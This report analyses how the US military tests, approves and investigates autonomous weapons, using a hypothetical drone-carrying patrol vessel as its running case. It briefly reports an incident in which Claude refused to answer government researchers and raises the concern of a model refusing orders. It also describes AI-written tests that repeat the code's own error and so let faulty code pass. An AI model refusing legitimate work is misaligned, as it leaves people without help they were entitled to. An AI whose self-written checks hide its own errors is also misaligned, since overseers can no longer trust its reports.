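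Simulation can supply the large number of trials needed, but the failure rate it gives applies only to the simulated conditions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties to build statistical confidence. A computer could run a million encounters overnight, and if none failed, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate in the simulator below 0.0003%. If nobody programmed the glare of a low sun on a wet lens, those encounters would not test how the system handles it.

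A few sea trials cannot confirm that the simulator predicts rare failures accurately. Suppose it predicts a failure rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 0.5%. Even 300 independent sea trials would have about a 22% chance of producing no failures, and the navy might conclude that the simulator was accurate. The navy can more easily check the simulator's predictions about things that happen in every trial, such as the distance at which the radar detects a boat. If those are wrong, the navy has no reason to believe its predictions about rare failures.

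Testing every combination of drones and conditions would take too many trials. In the earlier example, six kinds of drone in four berths gave 126 possible groups. If the navy also wants results for five sea states, four levels of light, three levels of traffic and three conditions of the satellite link, it has 22,680 combinations to test. At 300 clean trials each, that would take 6.8 million trials. Approving a single group of drones cuts the total to 54,000, which is still too many. The navy would have to restrict the vessel to fewer conditions, or argue that results in one condition also apply in another.

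Engineers often use combinatorial testing to reduce the number of cases. They might choose a few dozen runs that together include every pair of settings, such as each kind of drone in each sea state. The Pentagon's manual lists this method among the scientific advances that testers should draw on. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that the method's results are not valid for AI without information about how often each case occurs in real use. That is true of error rates, but the method is still a good way to find faults, such as a drone that loses messages only when it flies with an older model in rain. The navy should look for such faults before it starts counting clean trials.

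### Retesting after software updates

A clean test record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check, after the first operational tests, that later changes have not degraded critical safety features, and to test any new operating state. For an armed drone, the states might include looking at a ship, approaching it with the weapon locked, and attacking. If an update adds a state in which the drone circles and waits, testers must test that state. The whole system may need new operational tests if an update changes how the drone moves between states, for example by letting it go directly from looking to attacking.

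Many updates change only the recognition software, and testers can compare the old and new versions on the same recordings. *Physical AI* recommends McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where the two versions differ. Suppose the navy replays 3,000 recorded ship passages after an update that helps the software recognise disguised attack boats. The new version corrects 12 old errors and makes three new ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so the improvement is statistically significant. But if all three new errors are fishing boats labelled as attack craft, the navy should reject the update.

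AI now writes some of the updates. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. AI-generated code and automated tests must go through the same reviews as human work, or similarly rigorous ones, and developers remain accountable for them. Software teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction requires teams to detect and monitor unintended bias, although Hegseth rejected "equitable AI" in January.

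Human review can catch many problems in AI-generated code. In GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at a US Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, said teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. That figure suggests reviewers there are reading the code, but it doesn't show how many faults remain in the roughly 30% they accept.

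The tests may come from the same source as the code. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that AI tools can produce nearly complete applications and generate tests for software. Suppose one model writes both the program that keeps a drone inside its strip and the tests for that program. If the program treats nautical miles as kilometres, the tests may contain the same error, and the program would then pass. As with a drone that repeats the vessel's mistakes, the check has to come from another source, such as an engineer who writes the tests from the commander's requirements without seeing the code.

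Records of AI use in writing code also have gaps. War on the Rocks describes a command-and-control system that depends on hundreds of open-source packages, many of them maintained by volunteers who use AI tools. Nobody involved records which code AI wrote. The Pentagon can require its own teams to keep records, but it will struggle to reconstruct the history of a package that a volunteer wrote three years ago. For old packages, testing how the code behaves is more practical than tracing who wrote it.

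The instruction also directs the Pentagon's independent test office to accept automated results as evidence if they are realistic enough. This makes frequent updates practical, since a computer can replay thousands of recordings overnight. But recordings cannot show how a freighter's captain will react to a drone that behaves differently after an update. Someone at the test office has to notice this gap and insist on a trial at sea.

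### A smaller independent test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had 94 people before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery. He also ended its contractor support, which had supplied expertise its own staff lacked.

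The office has regained only some of its posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, up from 30 in June 2025. For the period before the cut, the posts in GAO's table add up to 89, while Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126. The naval warfare team, which would presumably oversee a vessel like the one in the patrol case, fell from 15 posts to six and then rose to eight.

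The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so staffing does not explain the whole drop. More worryingly, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts on a fast-track purchasing route in February 2026. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing on every route, but without the office's oversight, a service would largely be judging its own tests. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not identify a case of this happening.

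Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had removed its annual reports from public view, despite a legal duty to publish them. A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real concern for details such as the jamming frequency that defeats a drone, but a poor reason to withhold old reports that adversaries have had years to copy, or basic facts such as whether a weapon has completed its operational tests.

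### Learning in combat or testing first

In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said the Pentagon intended to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", by which he meant that a weapon still in testing cannot protect anybody. His September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones applies the same reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

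Project Agincourt is a Pentagon programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides evidence that a test range cannot, because a real enemy changes its jammers and disguises in ways that testers do not think of.

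The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational tests are designed to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. On this view, testing weapons before fielding them serves the same troops that fast fielding is meant to help. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warns that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians, which could lead host countries to restrict American access to their bases.

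A Senate bill would create a robotics command with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know the weapons well and could test them quickly, but its strong interest in seeing them pass could make its tests less independent.

Combat reveals some failures quickly, but it is a slow and unreliable test for the rare, hidden mistakes that matter most. When jamming brings down a drone, the operators know within minutes and engineers can start work on a fix. But if the vessel mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft and sinks it, the log may record a success, and there may be no survivors to correct it. Even if the navy could detect every such mistake, 30 combat patrols without one would support only the claim that the rate is below 10% per patrol.

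A navy could put the vessel into service early as an unarmed scout and have its software record which ships it would have attacked. People ashore would check those records against port registers and the camera drones' pictures. Ten vessels, each making one patrol a day, would observe 27,000 ship passages in a month. These patrols would cover real traffic and put far fewer people at risk, though the passages would not be independent trials because the vessels share software and often weather. Unarmed patrols could not test how a crew behaves when an armed drone approaches, or whether the drone breaks off its attack when the crew surrenders, so the navy would still have to stage those encounters before arming the vessel.

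## Getting approval in the United States

A US Navy programme would need permission before starting full development of the patrol vessel with armed drones, and again before sending it out, even if it had tested the vessel thoroughly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior review at both points for any autonomous weapon system outside a short list of exemptions, even if the system also has a semi-autonomous mode. Software picks the target in the strike and search versions of the patrol case, so both need senior review unless an exemption covers them.

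### Who decides, and when

Three officials must approve the weapon at each stage, before development and before fielding, so any one of them can stop it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, before fielding.

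For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. Smaller programmes begin it after a preliminary design review. A naval laboratory could therefore build an experimental vessel that picks its own targets, and test it on a range, before any of these officials had to approve it.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. How the navy buys the weapon makes no difference, so calling the vessel a prototype would not let the navy send it on a real armed patrol without approval. Unarmed patrols could start earlier, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms.

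The directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the department develops and then fields. This suggests that a finished vessel bought from a company needs only the approval before fielding. In that case, the officials would not see how the vessel handles human supervision until its design was already expensive to change.

A working group advises programmes on whether a weapon needs senior review. Its members come from offices responsible for policy, purchasing, research, law, AI and operational testing, and from the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, not contractors. But programmes do not have to consult the group. If an office accepted the argument that the vessel and its drones are separate systems and that neither is autonomous, it could classify them itself. The main protection against this is a requirement to document why a weapon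 is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

### What the officials have to verify

The table summarises the criteria for each decision, with an example from the patrol case.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding | Patrol case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have confirmed this | An officer signs the limits and renews permission every half hour |
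| Time and area | The weapon stops or asks an operator if it cannot finish within them | No separate criterion | The drone turns back if the corvette leaves the strip |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it take this into account | No separate criterion | A camera drone checks the ship first |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections and monitoring are in place | The drone rejects false orders |
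| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the software quickly | Trials include jamming and disguised boats |
| Training and controls | No separate criterion | Operators have adequate training and controls they can readily understand | Supervisors rehearse refusing a target |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use is consistent with them | Testers measure errors separately for fishing boats |
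| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review | The review allows attacks on only one class of corvette |

These questions are sensible, but the officials have to choose the pass marks themselves, such as 300 or 3,000 trials without a failure. They should agree on the figures before development, because once the money is spent, the programme's managers will be tempted to argue for whatever figure their vessel achieved.

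The list for fielding has no separate criterion on risk to non-targets. If the vessel's design changed between the two decisions, the officials would have to consider the risk to ferries under another criterion, such as testing or law.

### When a change needs a new review

A modified weapon needs new approvals, before development and again before fielding, if it differs so substantially from the approved version that it falls outside the original approval's scope. The relevant differences are in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets and the countermeasures it is likely to face. Adding converted fishing boats to the vessel's target list would clearly require new approvals, as would moving it from the patrol box to a strait with several times the traffic. A remotely operated boat also needs review if engineers add software that lets it choose targets, unless an exemption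 applies.

Software updates are harder to judge because the directive does not define "substantially". The programme could avoid some uncertainty by asking the officials to approve a range of versions. Their approval might, for example, cover any update to the recognition software that keeps the error rate for every type of civilian ship below a stated limit. A wider range would mean fewer reviews later, but the programme would need more evidence to justify it.

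### Exemptions for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels

Some weapons do not need senior review, although they still need testing, a legal review and the usual purchasing approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, other crewed platforms or staffed bases against objects in urgent or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that attack objects to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
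- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some kinds of jamming

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is oddly broad. A weapon on a crewed ship is exempt from senior review only if it is used for "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. These limits don't apply when the vessel has no crew. A navy can therefore avoid senior review more easily when it protects equipment than when it protects sailors, even though no crew would die if an uncrewed vessel were lost.

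Drones sent out to protect the patrol vessel could fall under this exemption, since the directive doesn't limit how far from the vessel they may fly. Suppose the radar detects an attack drone three nautical miles away, approaching at 100 knots, and the vessel immediately launches an interceptor drone that flies at 60 knots. They would meet after about 68 seconds, just over a nautical mile from the vessel. If a warning takes ten seconds to reach the supervisor and a recall takes five to return, the supervisor has about 50 seconds to call the interceptor off, so this is supervised defence against an object.

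Other cases are less clear:

| Situation | Senior review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel sends an interceptor against an attacking drone while the satellite link works | No | A supervisor can stop the defence against an object |
| The interceptor is designed to launch even when the link is down | Probably | Nobody can stop it |
| An armed drone attacks a boat that approaches with four people aboard | Unclear | The boat is an object, but its crew may die, and it may not be attacking |
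| A ship's crew fires at a camera drone, and an armed drone attacks the ship | Perhaps not | The camera drone is itself an uncrewed vehicle on operations |
| An armed drone attacks a corvette that has not threatened the vessel | Yes | The attack is not defence |
| The vessel jams an attacking drone's radio while the link is down | Probably not | The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require supervision |

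The attack on a ship whose crew fired at a camera drone shows the main problem with the wording. The directive requires the target to be "materiel", the military term for equipment, but does not expressly require that nobody be on board. A frightened fishing crew might shoot at a drone hovering over them at night. Read literally, the directive would not require the three senior officials to review a weapon designed to respond by sinking the crew's boat. The attack could still be unlawful, and a legal review ought to reject such a design.

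A better exemption would cover only uncrewed targets that are already attacking and are within a fixed distance of the vessel. It would still allow the interceptor in the example but require senior review in the case of the approaching boat.

A contractor could not reasonably describe the patrol vessel's attacks on corvettes as defence just because sinking every enemy warship in the area would protect the vessel. The exemptions depend on how the navy intends to use a weapon, and the vessel's mission includes attacking corvettes that pose no immediate threat to it. The vessel therefore needs senior review, even if its interceptors would not need it when sold separately. The directive also makes senior commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exemptions without approval.

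### Waivers in urgent cases

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for realistic testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment.

A waiver could save lives if a war began while 20 finished vessels were waiting for a decision. But the directive does not define urgency or require a waiver to expire, so a waiver granted in the first week of a war could remain in force for years. A waiver for the patrol vessel should name the area and the class of target, and end after perhaps 90 days unless the deputy secretary renews it.

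### Why a human does not have to be in the loop

The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. An officer can exercise the human judgment it requires by setting the mission limits before the vessel sails. If the officials are satisfied, they can approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

Official statements have helped sustain the belief that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 an official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. This describes what the department does, or says it does, and a later leader could change that practice without breaking the directive. People could also disagree about which decisions are "critical". The supervisor of the patrol vessel might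 include the launch of an armed drone, while the programme office might include only the final attack.

The official was responding to questions about the targeting doctrine revised in April, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. The chapter also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". This does not necessarily conflict with the official's reply, because the reply concerned the department's present systems.

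The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone creates "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The revision, which expanded the guidance on limiting harm to civilians, came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children.

The doctrine does not approve any weapon, so the strike version of the patrol case would still need senior review. But it could influence what the armed services ask industry to build, and outsiders cannot easily examine it because the military has not released it, even though it is unclassified. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

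### The order to update the directive

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 edition remains the best public guide to what a programme must do, but a navy office planning a vessel for 2028 cannot assume that the directive's requirements will stay the same.

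*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned clients that the memorandum could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego's office questioned in a letter whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and allies. The senator also asked whether the Pentagon briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

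Ninety days is enough time to clarify the definitions, for example by stating that the vessel and its drones count as one weapon system, but too short to establish whether a whole category of weapons can safely skip senior review. The most revealing parts of a new text would be the exemptions, the list of approving officials and the kinds of change that require another review. A small amendment to any of these could affect whether the patrol vessel is properly examined more than a new statement about human judgment would.

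### Project Agincourt and legal reviews of counter-drone weapons

Hegseth has also reorganised the offices that buy and use autonomous weapons. In a memorandum described in *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), he created the post of portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone projects. A team called Project Agincourt is to set up the command within a year.

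Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader, leads the project. He and his deputy issued a one-page timetable on 30 November, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They planned to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October.

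A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. But according to the timetable, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without new legislation. Hegseth could therefore give the command some of its intended powers before Congress votes.

The command could help a vessel whose drones, boats and software come from different offices, because one organisation would be responsible for making them work together. Its commander would not be among the officials who approve weapons under the 2023 directive. Keeping the commander out of approvals would matter more once a single command both bought the weapons and sent them into action.

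Many counter-drone weapons qualify for the defensive exemptions. For those that do, the legal review is one of the main remaining checks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected memorandum on such weapons that Hegseth issued on 5 November. The memorandum requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", and to report it to the task force that coordinates defences against drones.

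The original version, from late September, assigned a particular deputy general counsel to coordinate legal support and help with reviews before fielding. The correction removed both references. Military organisations must now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The department did not immediately explain the change. Using one adviser could make the reviews more consistent, but that adviser works for an organisation whose purpose is to field counter-drone weapons.

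Recording delays is reasonable, since a drone attack on an undefended base can kill people while lawyers wait for a document. But a lawyer who finds a serious fault also causes a delay. If the department counts every refusal as a risk, it should also count every approval that later goes wrong. Otherwise a lawyer who is unsure about the patrol vessel's interceptors has a clear reason to approve them.

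### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could write some of these arrangements into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported that the Senate committee approved its version on 12 June by 18 votes to 9. That version would allow the Pentagon to create a combatant command for autonomous systems and would require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. Hegseth announced such a command more than three months after the committee's vote. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee's bill also includes rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

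The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development and testing to purchasing and operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This could help the patrol vessel, because a fault found in one navy's recognition software may also exist in an army drone. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* described a framework for bringing new AI models into service quickly. It concerns the department's general AI platforms, so it would not replace senior review of a weapon.

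The House and Senate versions of the FY2027 NDAA reflect different attitudes to the Pentagon. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found the House friendlier to industry, while the Senate added many reporting requirements and restricted some officials' travel until they met set objectives. Reporting requirements could help Congress learn how often the department uses waivers, if lawmakers ask for the figures.

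Neither version had become law by mid-November. The House passed its bill on 22 July, mostly along party lines. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats opposed it largely because of the war in Iran. House leaders arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to it. The Senate's vote to begin debate on its own version had failed on 14 July.

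Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections, which left the old Congress little time to agree on a final text. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing the bill among Congress's unfinished tasks. The main obstacles were the size of the budget and the response to possible further military action against Iran, so the provisions on autonomy could fail for unrelated reasons. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time".

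### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Even if the officials approve a weapon, a supplier's contract might forbid the navy to use the supplier's software in it. The AI company Anthropic had such a restriction on its language model, Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

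In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it would put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, only if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

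Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Early in March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

#### Each side's argument

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

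The government argued that commanders cannot rely on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

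The government is right that a private company should not have the final decision on which weapons a country uses. A company can change its policy, and Anthropic could not see whether the department was following its terms. But a language model that assigned the patrol vessel's drones could satisfy an "any lawful use" clause and still make too many mistakes. Its developer may know about weaknesses that naval testers have not found. The department could require suppliers to disclose known failures to the officials who conduct senior review, without giving suppliers a veto. One of those officials, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, personally negotiated with Amodei.

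#### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because each law has its own route for appeals. The results differed:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two judges to one |
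| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the ban and told the company "we are very close here". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

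The D.C. Circuit did not require evidence of bad intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company cannot access the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

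The courts viewed that incident very differently. The California court noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the government version would behave in combat. A model that refuses an order at a critical moment is still a fair concern, but testers can check any supplier's model for that fault.

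On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that depend on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins. The June presidential memorandum extended the policy to other suppliers. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, Crowell & Moring report.

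Suppose a contractor had built the patrol vessel's tasking software on Claude. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. If an officer did so, the contractor would have to replace the model that assigns jobs to the drones, and the navy would have to repeat many of its tests. If the new software differed enough to fall outside the original approval, the vessel would also need another senior review.

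## Recording what happened and deciding who is responsible

Suppose the patrol vessel has passed every review, but its satellite link fails at 04:10. At 04:18 the vessel orders an armed drone to attack contact 74. Five minutes later the drone hits a 12-metre fishing boat and kills three of the four people aboard. The link returns at 04:41, and the supervisor learns of the attack from the log.

The mission limits should have prevented this, because they ended permission to attack when the link failed and allowed attacks only on a 60-metre corvette. The drone also carried its own copy of the limits and should have rejected the order. Perhaps the commander had signed wider limits that night after a warning about small attack boats. A technician might have loaded an old file into both machines, or a software update might have introduced a fault that the maker already knew about. Each explanation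 suggests that a different person is responsible, and the wreckage alone would not show which one is correct.

### What investigators would need

| Record | Where it is | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Raw radar and camera data on contact 74 | Vessel and camera drone | Whether nets, lights or people were visible before the attack |
| Software versions and stored limits | Vessel and each drone | Whether the machines ran what the navy had tested and approved |
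| Every order, including refused ones, with the permission behind it | Sender and recipient | Which machine first broke a limit |
| Times of each message and of the link failure | Vessel, drones and command post | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack |
| The supervisor's screen, alarms, keystrokes and other tasks | Command post | What the supervisor knew before 04:10 |
| Signed limits, traffic briefings, test results and the maker's warnings | Offices ashore | What the people who authorised the patrol knew |

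The raw data matters because a log that contains only "attack craft, 93%" records the mistake but doesn't help explain it. With the original images and the exact software version, engineers can run the identification again. They can then brighten the picture, or remove the mast from it, and see whether the label changes. This might show that the software mislabels any boat with a mast at night, though it would not fully explain the neural network's decision.

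### Records that outlast the craft

The armed drone destroys itself when it attacks, so it has to send its last images and decisions to another machine before impact. The camera drone overhead could store them even if jamming blocks the patrol vessel's radio. The vessel may also sink, so a navy could fit it with a data capsule that floats free. The current international standard for voyage data recorders, which large merchant ships carry, includes a similar capsule.

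Sending everything ashore during the patrol is impractical. One camera recording at five megabits a second produces 13.5 gigabytes in six hours, which would take more than six days to send over a 200-kilobit link. The same link could send a two-kilobyte order in less than a tenth of a second. The vessel should therefore send its orders and alarms immediately and keep the video on board.

To make tampering visible, the vessel can give each log entry a hash, a short number that software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who altered the 04:18 order would also have to recompute every later hash. Someone with full control of the vessel's computer could do that. The vessel should therefore regularly send its latest hash to a record-keeper outside the command that ran the patrol, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes on file.

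This protection has a gap during the outage, when no hash can reach the shore. The vessel and drones can exchange hashes by radio, so a forger would have to change several logs in the same way. The vessel can also send its latest hash automatically at 04:41, before anyone ashore has time to react. But a hash only shows whether an entry has changed, so the hashes would not reveal the error if the software had recorded the fishing boat as an attack craft.

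Protecting a vessel's data in case of capture can conflict with the need for evidence. Hardware that erases its keys when someone opens the case might make the log unreadable to the navy as well as to the captor. To avoid this, the vessel could encrypt the log with a public key while the navy keeps the matching private key ashore.

### The Kargu-2 claim

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from a case that lacked such records. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya published a report that covered fighting there in 2020. It said retreating forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to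 an operator.

The panel did not establish that an autonomous drone had killed anyone, although some news outlets presented this as the first such killing. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that a particular drone had selected its own target. The phrase "remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved, and the sentence about programming describes what the drones could do. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying so, and its marketing had advertised autonomous operation.

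Wreckage could prove that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one leave the same fragments. Investigators would need the drone's log or the operator's records to establish how a target was chosen, and the panel published neither.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The article relies largely on unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not published its own inquiry.

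Physical evidence helped with the question of who fired. In the first days, a munitions researcher told Reuters that investigators would normally examine weapon remnants (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). By 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

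It was impossible to tell from the remnants why the missiles were aimed at a school. The officials told Bloomberg that the site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound and that the main military intelligence database still listed it that way. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a painted playground in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. Planners then fed the old classification and other potential targets into Maven, Palantir's targeting software. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes.

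AI's role is less clear than many headlines suggested. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though it was unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites former military officials who blamed people, not AI, for the outdated data. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

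It is also unknown whether a slower review would have caught the error. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the school before the strike, and the officials could not determine whether their usual checks would have been enough. A record of what Maven displayed about the site, who looked at it and whether they opened a recent image would help answer both questions.

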